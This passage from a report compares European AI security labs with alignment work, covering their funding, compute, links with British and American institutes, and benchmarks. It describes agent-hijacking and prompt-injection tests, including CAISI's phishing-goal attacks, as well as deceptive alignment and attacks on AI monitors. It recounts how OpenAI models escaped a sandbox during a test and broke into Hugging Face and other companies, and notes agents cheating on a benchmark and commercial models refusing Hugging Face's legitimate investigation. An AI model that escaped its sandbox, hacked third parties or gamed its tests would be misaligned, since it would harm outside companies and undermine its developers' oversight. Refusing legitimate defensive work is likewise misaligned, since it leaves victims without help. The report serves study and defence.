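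On 10 November 2025, Switzerland and the EU signed an agreement that restored Swiss participation in EU programmes from the beginning of that year (Swiss government, *Switzerland and EU sign agreement on Swiss participation in EU programmes*, 2025). Successful Swiss applicants now get their money from the European Commission and can coordinate projects again (UKRO, *Switzerland is now associated to Horizon Europe*, 2025). Switzerland has full access to calls in strategic areas, including AI, in the 2026–2027 work programme (Euresearch, *Current Association Status*). A university in Zurich or Lausanne could therefore coordinate a future project like ELSA.

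Switzerland pays a compulsory contribution to take part in EU research projects. In June 2026, parliament approved an extra CHF 58.3 million for it, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss parliament grants millions for EU research projects*. The government was considering cutting CHF 40 million elsewhere in the 2027 budget to offset the cost. If that money came out of domestic research, Swiss labs would in effect be paying for part of their return to EU projects.

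### Computing power

Much of the security research at these labs needs little computing power. An attack that recovered training data from ChatGPT and another that recovered part of two older OpenAI models each cost $200 or less in queries. The shadow models for a LiRA attack on a small image classifier take about 26 hours to train one after another. Testing one agent on all of PostTrainBench takes up to 280 hours on a single graphics processor.

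Training a large language model takes a lot of computing power. Meta reported that its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, took about 31 million hours of processor time on Nvidia H100 chips. Alps, the Swiss national supercomputer in Lugano, has about 10,750 comparable Nvidia chips. JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre in Germany, has about 24,000 and is the largest machine of EuroHPC, the European partnership that buys and runs supercomputers.

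| Machine | Time to train Meta's 2024 model, doing nothing else |
|---|---|
| Alps | about 120 days |
| JUPITER | about 54 days |

Climate scientists, physicists and many others share the national supercomputers, so no single project could take over a whole machine for four months. The calculation also assumes that the chips run as efficiently as Meta's did. Alps is big enough for serious work on language models, and Swiss researchers trained the open model Apertus on it. But AI companies have since built clusters several times the size of JUPITER, so the comparison with a 2024 model makes the public machines look more competitive than they are.

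The gap in money is similar. If an hour on one of these chips costs €2, Meta's 31 million hours would cost €62 million, more than six times ELSA's budget and about two and a half times ELLIOT's. ELLIOT reduces this problem by including supercomputing centres in its consortium. According to CORDIS's *Developing open multimodal foundation models for real-world, data-rich applications*, this is meant to ensure that the project has enough computing power. Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona's *ELLIOT* lists centres in Jülich, Barcelona, Italy and Finland among the partners.

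Switzerland is also spending more on its own computers. The 2026 budget includes CHF 26.5 million for HPCN-28, ETH Zurich's high-performance computing programme. Mesot has called for an AI equivalent of CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that many countries fund jointly.

Limited computing power restricts which questions a lab can answer by itself. A researcher can attack a commercial model through its public interface, or study an open model's weights, without owning a large cluster. But to find out how training causes a flaw in a large model, researchers have to train it several times in different ways. Souly and colleagues did this in their study of data poisoning, but most of them worked at Anthropic or British institutes rather than at universities in continental Europe.

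### How much freedom the money buys

Supporters of public funding argue that it lets researchers choose their own questions and work on them for years. The labs' records support the claim about choice, at least for core funding and grants to individuals. Flammarion's group at EPFL moved from the theory of neural networks to jailbreaks, and Hein in Tübingen moved from image classifiers to language models. A group leader with a secure post can change subjects without waiting for a funder to announce a programme on the new one.

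Consortia are slower. ELSA began in September 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, with a plan built around applications such as health, self-driving cars and document processing. When Engel announced the one-year extension in 2025, she listed language models among the new developments it would let members study. But members had already added privacy in language models to their programme by February 2024, and they ran the competition that year.

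Critics also say that European consortia spread money too thinly and tie researchers to a common agenda. In ELSA's case, spreading the money thinly probably made the common agenda less binding, because a lab that gets €96,000 a year from a consortium and several times that from other sources has little reason to reorganise its research around the consortium's plan. ELSA may have increased contact between labs more than it changed what any one of them studied. Larger grants to fewer members could have changed their research more, but the institutions left out would have lost those contacts.

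Public money also gives a lab only partial independence from AI companies. A professor whose salary comes from the state can publish an embarrassing flaw in a commercial product without risking her job. But Tramèr has had research awards from Google and Amazon, and Andriushchenko has taken part in red-teaming for OpenAI and Anthropic. Even well-funded public labs look to industry for things their governments don't provide, including early access to new models. These connections don't show that the companies influenced any result, and both researchers have published successful attacks on those companies' models.

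Whether funding is long-term depends on the funder. The Hector Foundation has committed funding for ten years and ERC grants last up to five, while ELSA started with three years of funding. A doctorate often takes about four years, so a student who started with ELSA in September 2022 would have needed the extension or another grant to finish.

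## Links with British and American AI safety organisations

These labs receive money from American foundations. In Britain and the United States, their researchers also mentor fellows in training programmes, build tests with government institutes and write papers with staff at AI companies. A few people account for most of these links, above all Tramèr in Zurich and Andriushchenko in Tübingen.

### Mentors and fellows

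MATS is a non-profit that trains people for careers in AI safety research. In its summer 2026 programme, fellows spent 12 weeks on a project with a mentor, and MATS gave them housing and office space in Berkeley or London. The mentors mostly come from AI companies and British and American research organisations, but MATS also has mentor profiles for Tramèr and Andriushchenko. Andriushchenko's profile lists his own project stream, on topics such as monitoring, deception and tests for dangerous capabilities.

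Doctoral students from these labs also become MATS fellows. Panfilov, whom Andriushchenko co-supervises in Tübingen, joined a group of fellows with mentors from Google DeepMind in the winter of 2025–26. His project was to attack detectors that read a model's internal activations. He and his colleagues had recently recommended such detectors after finding that they catch fake harmful answers.

MATS pays well by the standards of European research networks. In autumn 2026, it offered each fellow $5,000 a month for living costs and $8,000 a month for computing. If ELSA's members had shared its four-year budget equally, each would have had about €8,000 a month for all expenses.

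MATS reports that 80% of those who completed its programme before 2025 now work on AI safety. Applicants are already interested in the subject, so many of them might have gone into it without the programme.

### Tests that governments and companies reuse

AgentHarm, a test of whether AI agents carry out harmful tasks, has 14 authors, nine from Gray Swan AI and five from the UK AI Security Institute. EPFL appears only as Andriushchenko's second affiliation. Andriushchenko and colleagues built the test on Inspect, the institute's free software for evaluating models. They kept 30% of the tasks secret and run these only on their own copies of the models, on a cloud service that doesn't pass the questions on to the developers, so no company can train its model on them.

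Researchers at ETH Zurich built the AgentDojo test, which governments later adopted. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American government, used it to attack an agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to prompt injection. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, CAISI staff write that they spent several days fixing bugs in AgentDojo and adding new goals for the attacker, such as sending a personalised phishing email to everyone the user was due to meet.

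They then worked with the UK institute to design new attacks on this model, developing them on some of AgentDojo's office tasks and testing them on the others. The best ready-made attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the best new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, which they had not used for development.

CAISI also repeated attacks with five different goals 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If every attack had a 57% chance of success on each attempt, 25 attempts would almost always include a success, so the remaining 20% must come from cases in which the agent resisted nearly every time. A single average does not show this difference between cases. Anthropic has since replaced the model, but CAISI published its changes to the test, and the UK institute's library of evaluations now includes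 the extended version.

Andriushchenko writes on his homepage that DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Anthropic and the UK institute have evaluated new models with the labs' tests JailbreakBench and AgentHarm.

AgentDojo also won a first prize in SafeBench, a competition run by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, for tests that help reduce harm from AI. Invariant Labs' *AgentDojo wins $50,000 prize in the SafeBench competition* describes the test as the result of joint research by the company and ETH Zurich. The Center for AI Safety's *Winners* lists three first prizes, from a total prize fund of $250,000. Schmidt Sciences, which also funds Tramèr's and Andriushchenko's research, provided the money.

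### Red-teaming and access to models

AI companies invite outside researchers to attack their models. Andriushchenko has done such testing for OpenAI and Anthropic. He doesn't state on his homepage which models he tested or on what terms, so outsiders can't tell how much the companies let him publish.

The SPY Lab's best-known attacks on commercial models used interfaces open to any paying customer. The researchers still needed some cooperation from the companies, such as OpenAI's permission to recover the last layer of two of its models.

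### The International AI Safety Report

The UK government commissioned the International AI Safety Report, an annual summary of the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do and how to manage its risks. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal chairs it, and staff at the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, organise the work. Andriushchenko was one of three chapter leads and oversaw the sections on current and future capabilities, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs contribute to the International AI Safety Report 2026*. Bernhard Schölkopf, also of the ELLIS Institute, was a senior adviser in both 2025 and 2026.

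The role gives a researcher in Tübingen a say in what many governments read about AI, though it does not involve making policy recommendations.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) name 33 writers and 24 senior advisers. None of them lists ETH Zurich, EPFL, CISPA, Amsterdam or Groningen as an affiliation, although one writer is at Maastricht University. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland, nominated members of a separate panel that commented on drafts, but most machine learning security labs in those three countries had no part in the writing.

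### Counting shared papers

Nobody seems to have published a study of co-authorship between these labs and the British and American organisations. A rough count is possible for one researcher, Tramèr, whose CV lists 26 conference papers from May 2024 to April 2026. Nicholas Carlini, who worked at Google DeepMind and moved to Anthropic in 2025, co-wrote 13 of them. Two of the 26, JailbreakBench and the paper on the 2024 attack-and-defence competition, have co-authors from CISPA or EPFL.

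Tramèr wrote half of his recent conference papers with Carlini, a researcher at American companies, and far fewer with researchers at the two best-known neighbouring institutions. He and Carlini had published together before he started his lab, while he was a doctoral student at Stanford. The count therefore reflects their close working relationship more than a general policy of the lab or of ETH Zurich.

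CISPA also has a link with Anthropic through Matthew Jagielski, who co-wrote *Curation Leaks* with three CISPA researchers. He also co-wrote five of Tramèr's 26 papers, and Carlini was a co-author of all five.

### Moves to companies and start-ups

Javier Rando, who worked on data poisoning and unlearning as a doctoral student in Tramèr's lab, has moved to Anthropic. Tramèr's CV still lists him among the lab's nine members and notes the move. Panfilov planned to intern at Meta's Superintelligence Labs in 2026.

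Struppek earned his doctorate at TU Darmstadt, worked at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, and joined FAR.AI, an American non-profit that does AI safety research, in November 2025. Before joining FAR.AI, he studied memorisation in image generators with Boenisch and Dziedzic of CISPA.

Tramèr co-founded Invariant Labs in Zurich in 2024 to make AI agents more secure. According to his automatically compiled profile on Humantic AI, the security company Snyk bought it less than a year later.

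Most of Andriushchenko's former students have not gone to AI companies. Of the 12 people he lists as having finished projects with him, seven went on to further study, mostly in Switzerland. One of these seven, Edoardo Debenedetti, later built AgentDojo at ETH Zurich. The other five went to firms, including Swisscom and Credit Suisse. Only one of them, a software engineering intern at Meta, joined a company that builds leading language models. Most of the 12 did bachelor's or master's projects, so the list is weak evidence of where his doctoral students will go.

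### Uneven links

| Group | Training programmes | Government institutes | AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPY Lab, ETH Zurich | Tramèr is a MATS mentor | British and American institutes extended AgentDojo; Rando co-wrote a poisoning study with British institute staff | Half of Tramèr's recent papers with Carlini; Rando now at Anthropic |
| Andriushchenko's group, Tübingen | Andriushchenko is a MATS mentor; Panfilov was a MATS fellow | AgentHarm, with the British institute | Red-teaming for OpenAI and Anthropic |
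| CISPA | No known case | No known case | *Curation Leaks*, with Jagielski |
| Dutch interpretability groups | Hanna was a fellow at Anthropic | No known case | Hanna's circuit-tracing library, from the same fellowship |

The table probably understates the links in the last two rows, because Tramèr and Andriushchenko publish detailed lists of their collaborators, mentoring and funders, while CISPA has no comparable public list. But the difference in links is too large for the public lists to explain all of it.

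Individual researchers' careers explain some of these links. Andriushchenko took his master's degree at Saarland University in Saarbrücken, next to CISPA, and at Tübingen, according to the Tübingen AI Center. He made his British and American contacts later, through his work on language models at EPFL and Gray Swan. Researchers take their contacts with them when they move, so an institution can gain or lose most of its links when one person arrives or leaves.

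Subject matter may also affect these links. MATS recruits for alignment, control, security and governance, which are close to the work of Andriushchenko's group, whereas many CISPA researchers study the privacy of people whose data appears in training sets. The Dutch groups work in computational linguistics, which has its own conferences, but MATS advertised its summer 2026 programme on a mailing list for computational linguists, so this gap may narrow.

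A lab can influence British and American work without any of these links. CAISI tested Claude for vulnerability to indirect prompt injection, an attack that researchers at CISPA had helped to name two years earlier.

### What each side gains

The labs gain readers and users who can act on their results. Benchmarks are usually used by other researchers, but a government institute that adopts one can use it to test models that ministers are worried about. Students get mentors and computing power that their universities may not be able to offer. Researchers who know the companies well can also explain them to the public at home. Maksym Andriushchenko, for example, commented for German journalists in July 2026 after an OpenAI model had exploited a weakness in its test environment, according to Science Media Center Germany (*Maksym Andriushchenko, Ph.D*).

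The British and American organisations get tests they don't have to build themselves. CAISI, for example, only had to extend AgentDojo. AI companies get outside researchers who attack their systems and find flaws before criminals do, and they can hire the best of these researchers.

### Does closeness cost independence?

A company that invites a researcher to test an unreleased model can also stop inviting them. This might make the researcher slower to publish an embarrassing result, and nobody outside would notice. The risk is small for released models, since anyone can query them. AgentHarm's secret tasks don't remove the risk for unreleased models, because researchers can't run the tasks on those models without the company's permission.

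Losing experienced students is a more immediate problem for the labs, because fourth-year doctoral students often supervise younger ones. Universities can't match AI companies' salaries, and MATS tells applicants to one of its streams that its fellows often go on to work at places such as Anthropic, Redwood Research and OpenAI. But people who leave may keep working with their old labs. The large study of data poisoning that Rando co-wrote still listed ETH Zurich as an affiliation, and the SPY Lab could hardly have paid for it alone. Some also come back. Abdelnabi left Microsoft Research for Tübingen, and Andriushchenko had worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK institute before he took his post there.

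It is harder to tell whether foreign funders shape what the labs study. Tramèr's CV lists six grants for 2024, all from American funders with an interest in AI safety. His most recent grant from the Swiss National Science Foundation dates from 2023. But his papers were already mostly about privacy leaks, poisoning and adversarial examples before 2024, so the funders seem to have chosen a lab that was already doing what they wanted. Tramèr also gives reasons of his own in a statement for the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that works on extreme risks. He argues that new abilities can appear suddenly in AI systems, so it is important to think about existential threats early, and that this research is already useful for today's systems.

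The influence is easier to see in Andriushchenko's group. He refers applicants who ask about the group's work to the International AI Safety Report, Google DeepMind's paper on its approach to safety, and Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for research proposals. The group studies Google DeepMind's models, and Open Philanthropy now supports the group. All three documents cover a wide range of topics, so he has plenty of choice, but a student who starts from them is still more likely to pick a problem that matters to a large AI developer than one that matters to, say, a hospital with its own small model.

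## Security and trustworthy AI compared with alignment

A student's choice of problem also depends on where she expects harm to come from. Suppose an AI agent that handles a shop's refunds wrongly pays out €50 once in every 10,000 conversations, an average loss of half a cent per conversation. A thief who finds the wording that triggers the mistake can repeat it 10,000 times and take €500,000, so security researchers judge the agent by its worst case.

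The agent can also fail without a thief. If the shop tells it to raise customer satisfaction scores, it may start refunding anyone who hints at a bad review. This is an alignment failure, and better protection against thieves would not fix it.

### ELSA's research agenda

The security framing is clearest in ELSA's *Facing the Grand Challenges of Secure and Safe AI* (2023), a research agenda whose five editors include Battista Biggio of Cagliari and Mario Fritz of CISPA. It has three "grand challenges":

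- Technical Robustness and Safety: building AI systems that withstand attacks and unfamiliar situations, with proofs where possible. The test cases are self-driving cars and detectors of malicious Android apps.
- Robust Private Collaborative Learning: letting hospitals, for example, train a model together without showing each other their records. Researchers look for formal limits on what the model reveals about any patient and on the damage a dishonest participant can do.
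- Human Agency and Oversight: making sure that people can understand what a system does and step in. This requires interpretable models, as well as laws and institutions that hold someone responsible.

ELSA's editors argue for proofs because most machine learning aims for a low average error, while an attacker may search for the inputs on which a deployed system does worst. Patching each attack leads to an arms race, which they call "neither satisfying nor sustainable" because the next attack may break the patch. They want methods that rule out whole types of attack for good. Such methods first need a threat model, since nobody can prove that a system resists an attacker whose abilities are undefined.

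Tests of published defences with adaptive attacks, by Tramèr, Nasr and their colleagues, support the warning about arms races. It is less clear that proofs can replace such defences. The editors concede that certified methods don't scale to complex networks and that every guarantee depends on how realistic its model of the attacker is. Where no proof is available, they recommend systematic testing, backup systems and monitoring. Some of the goals also conflict. For example, explaining why a model refused a loan can reveal something about the people in its training data.

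The third challenge comes closest to alignment. The editors write that machines must remain "our servants and not our masters", and that a system can't count as safe and secure until people understand its models well enough to oversee it. No large language model meets that standard, since even the best circuit tracing explains only part of what a model does with a particular prompt. But the editors' discussion of language models mostly covers prompt injection, jailbreaks and privacy. They say the larger debate about alignment also deserves attention, but they concentrate on "the imminent risks of the current technology".

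### Agendas that start from the system

According to ELLIS Institute Tübingen, Andriushchenko's group wants to reduce the risks from general-purpose AI models, and its description of this purpose doesn't mention an attacker. The institute says the group studies how models generalise because developers need to know this to steer them.

Training examples never specify what a model should do in every situation. An agent that learns to book trips from a thousand rated examples might learn to book what the traveller wants, or to book whatever gets a high rating. Both rules fit every example, and they lead to different bookings only when a bad trip would get a high rating. Geirhos and colleagues described the same problem in image classifiers and called it shortcut learning. The consequences can be worse with an agent, because it acts on the rule it has learned.

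The word "security" can cover both framings. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which built AgentHarm with Andriushchenko, was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. That month, the government announced the new name and a stronger focus on security, including national security, according to techUK's *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025). The institute's mission is to understand the most serious risks from AI, which could include both criminals using chatbots and agents that misbehave on their own.

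AISI organises its agenda around priority risks and possible solutions. It says it can't publish all its methods because the work is sensitive. ELSA's editors call openness non-negotiable and cite cryptography, where researchers have long regarded open algorithms as essential to security.

American funders have separated the two subjects more sharply. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) cites a National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems that excludes "research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries". DARPA, the American defence research agency, had a separate programme for that. The paper compares this with nuclear power, where safety and security rules developed differently. The International Atomic Energy Agency has suggested that the two communities would benefit from working together more.

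### Where "trustworthy AI" comes from

European policy has a third vocabulary, which covers attacks and unintended behaviour along with much else. In 2019, a High-Level Expert Group appointed by the European Commission published ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, which they said should be lawful, ethical and robust. The group listed seven requirements:

- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
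- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

ELSA took the names of two of its grand challenges from this list almost word for word.

The EU's AI Act, which the European Parliament approved in March 2024, repeats the principles in a recital, an introductory passage that explains a law's aims. Its binding rules depend on risk. The Act bans some uses, such as social scoring, and sets strict requirements for high-risk ones, such as recruitment. It also has rules for general-purpose models, with extra duties for developers of models that pose a "systemic risk".

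Article 15 of the EU AI Act uses the language of security research. It requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to change their behaviour, and it mentions adversarial examples. Biggio's group helped to start research on adversarial examples.

Other rules are deliberately vague. For example, the Act calls for "appropriate" explainability and leaves courts to decide what that means. Developers need more specific criteria to check a model against the Act.

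### How COMPL-AI turned the law into tests

*COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov et al., 2024) translates the EU AI Act into tests for language models. The team, which included Martin Vechev and Robin Staab, came from ETH Zurich, INSAIT in Sofia and the company LatticeFlow AI.

The researchers first collected the requirements from the whole Act and sorted them under its ethical principles. They then restated each requirement as a property that machine learning researchers already study, and finally chose existing benchmarks for it. For example, Article 15's rule about attacks by outsiders became "cyberattack resilience", which they measured with two collections of handwritten attack prompts. Every benchmark gives a score from 0 to 1, and they combined the scores with unweighted averages because the Act doesn't rank its requirements.

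They ran up to 23 benchmarks on 12 models. The table shows five of them.

| Model (2024 or earlier) | Overall | Robustness and safety | Privacy and data | Transparency | Fairness | Social and environmental |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.82 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
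| Llama 2 70B | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.98 |

(The researchers couldn't run every test on the first two models and took some of their scores from published reports.)

No model did well on everything. The models differ most on robustness, where the smaller ones tend to do poorly, but the average scores obscure this. Mistral 7B scores less than half as high as GPT-4 Turbo on robustness but is only 0.12 behind overall.

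The high privacy scores are misleading. Every model got a perfect score on the test for leaked personal data, but Guldimann and colleagues explain that current benchmarks can't detect memorisation in any of them. Nasr and colleagues had recovered thousands of memorised passages from ChatGPT the year before. The cyberattack resilience scores may also overstate the models' safety, because the attack prompts weren't adapted to each model.

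The transparency score also includes tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding, because the Act requires developers to document what a model can do. A more capable model therefore looks more transparent, even if its developer discloses less about it.

To assess interpretability, the researchers tested whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model assigns 90% confidence to each of 100 answers and gets 70 right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. The test helps users decide when to trust an answer, but it doesn't explain how the model reached that answer.

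The two requirements closest to alignment have no test. The researchers found nothing in the principle of human oversight that applies to a model by itself, since oversight depends on the system around it. They did identify corrigibility as a requirement, but found no clear technical definition or benchmark for it and called for more research. The Act's wording is about whether people can easily correct or reverse the outcome of using an AI system, whereas corrigibility in alignment research usually means that the system lets people correct it or shut it down.

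COMPL-AI has since moved to Inspect, the UK institute's evaluation software. The COMPL-AI project page now has a public leaderboard, although Guldimann and colleagues wrote in the original paper that they did not aim to rank models. LatticeFlow AI's press release *COMPL-AI Identifies Critical Compliance Gaps in DeepSeek Models* reports weaknesses in cybersecurity and bias in smaller models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The title overstates what the method can show, because Guldimann and colleagues warn that their results have no legal force.

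### The objections on each side

Security researchers can object that many alignment claims are impossible to check. ELSA's editors hold that a property such as robustness has a clear meaning only once the threat is defined. Similarly, "this model is aligned" means little until someone specifies which situations the claim covers and what would count as a failure. COMPL-AI's difficulty with corrigibility is an example.

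Deceptive alignment is even harder to detect, because a model that behaves well in every test may be well behaved or may recognise when it is being tested. More good results on the same kind of test can't show which is true.

Some alignment researchers have designed experiments that avoid this problem. Abdelnabi and Salem varied a model's awareness of being tested, so their results could have contradicted their claim that it matters. Rank and colleagues set the rules for PostTrainBench in advance, so they could count violations. Neither study had an attacker, but both had the precision that a threat model is supposed to provide. The objection therefore applies to particular claims about alignment but not to the whole subject.

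Alignment researchers can object that work on attacks and defences misses systems that misbehave without an attacker. Some security specialists accept that this can happen. Educated Guesswork's *AI Security Policy* states that AI systems "can misbehave badly" even under non-adversarial conditions.

The objection also applies to security guarantees. CaMeL protects an agent's plan from hidden instructions, but it depends on the model that writes the plan being trustworthy. If that model pursued an unintended goal, only CaMeL's security policies could stop it. ELSA's advice to use backup systems has a similar weakness if the backup is another language model, since Goel and colleagues found that the best models increasingly make the same mistakes.

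### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced, unreleased model on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability from the University of California, Berkeley. According to Lewis Silkin's *Houdini meet AI agents* (2026), OpenAI prompted the models to "pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths". The Star's *Creator of test that OpenAI models tried to cheat sounds alarm* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also lowered the guardrails that normally prevent cyberattacks.

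The models found a vulnerability in their sandbox, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later found that the models had also got into customer environments at other AI infrastructure companies (ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026)).

Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face, says the agents were looking for the answers to their test, not trying to take control of the company's infrastructure as a typical hacker might. In Swissinfo's *Switzerland's open AI model could help guard the web*, he compares them to a student who hacks into the teacher's laptop instead of studying. The agents were taking OpenAI's own test, not working for an outside attacker.

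Experts disagreed about how to describe this. Viliam Lisý of the Czech Technical University in Prague stressed that nobody had asked the model to escape (AIC's *AI Models on the Run*). Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that the agent had merely cheated, not gone rogue: "It was asked to do something, and it did it."

Both descriptions are accurate. OpenAI wanted the models to hack, but only inside the test. Because alignment concerns what developers intend, breaking into another company was an alignment failure even if the models were still working on their assigned task. Swissinfo reports that OpenAI called the behaviour "misaligned" with its developers' instructions.

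Anselm Küsters, of the European think tank cep, calls the incident a textbook case of reward hacking, meaning getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the scoring. He nevertheless concludes in *OpenAI Model Attacks Hugging Face* that the risk comes from the freedom to act that OpenAI gave the model, not from the model itself.

The natural first step in securing the sandbox would have been a threat model that named the AI model as the attacker and listed the test software and network connections as what it could see and change. Analysts who run a computer virus assume that it will try to get out, and they should assume the same of a model that has orders to hack and fewer safeguards. ELSA's method is well suited to this, although in its 2023 agenda the AI system is mostly the target of attacks rather than the attacker.

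A sound sandbox would have stopped this break-in. Better-aligned models might also have stayed inside the sandbox while working on a hacking task, but that is less certain. A sandbox would not, however, have kept the models from pursuing a high score too strongly. Many useful agents also need internet access, so their developers can't rely on isolation alone. The cheating in PostTrainBench could have suggested that agents would also cheat on a hacking test, but not that they would break into another company to do it.

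Safeguards also hindered the defence. Tunstall told Swissinfo that when Hugging Face tried to use leading commercial models to find out what had happened, they blocked its requests for security reasons, and the company had to use open models. Refusal training is a rough way to keep a model to its developers' intentions if the model can't distinguish an attacker from a victim.

Andrei Kucharavy, who leads security for the Swiss open model Apertus and teaches at the University of Applied Sciences and Arts of Western Switzerland, told Swissinfo that "the main problem is the lack of supervision of the frontier labs" and called for legislation covering all AI developers. His view is closest to ELSA's third challenge, in which technical safeguards depend on institutions that can enforce them. The scientists who signed the open letter in October asked for more work on both alignment and security.

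### Signs of convergence

Researchers and officials had begun to bring the two framings together before the break-in. Angelov lists two contributions by ELSA to workshops of the EU AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees general-purpose models. One was a panel on "Loss of Control" at a workshop on evaluating systemic risks. Loss of control, a central worry in alignment research, usually means that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. The other was a talk about what developers of general-purpose models have and have not learnt from cybersecurity.

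ELSA members also wrote an expert study on implementing the Act's rules for labelling AI-generated content, and worked with the organisation SaferAI on how AI affects cybersecurity risks. These entries show that the AI Office and others consulted security researchers, but not how much influence the researchers had.

European rules now also combine the terms. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models has a chapter called "Safety and Security", alongside chapters on transparency and copyright. According to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025), independent experts wrote the voluntary code to help developers show that they comply with the Act. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of an international conference, defines safe AI as "trustworthy, reliable, and secure".

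The two fields share some methods as well as vocabulary. Tübingen researchers recommend using adaptive attacks to test the AI monitors that supervise untrusted agents. These attacks assume that the attacker knows the defence. The assumption comes from research on adversarial examples, but here the attacker may be the agent itself.
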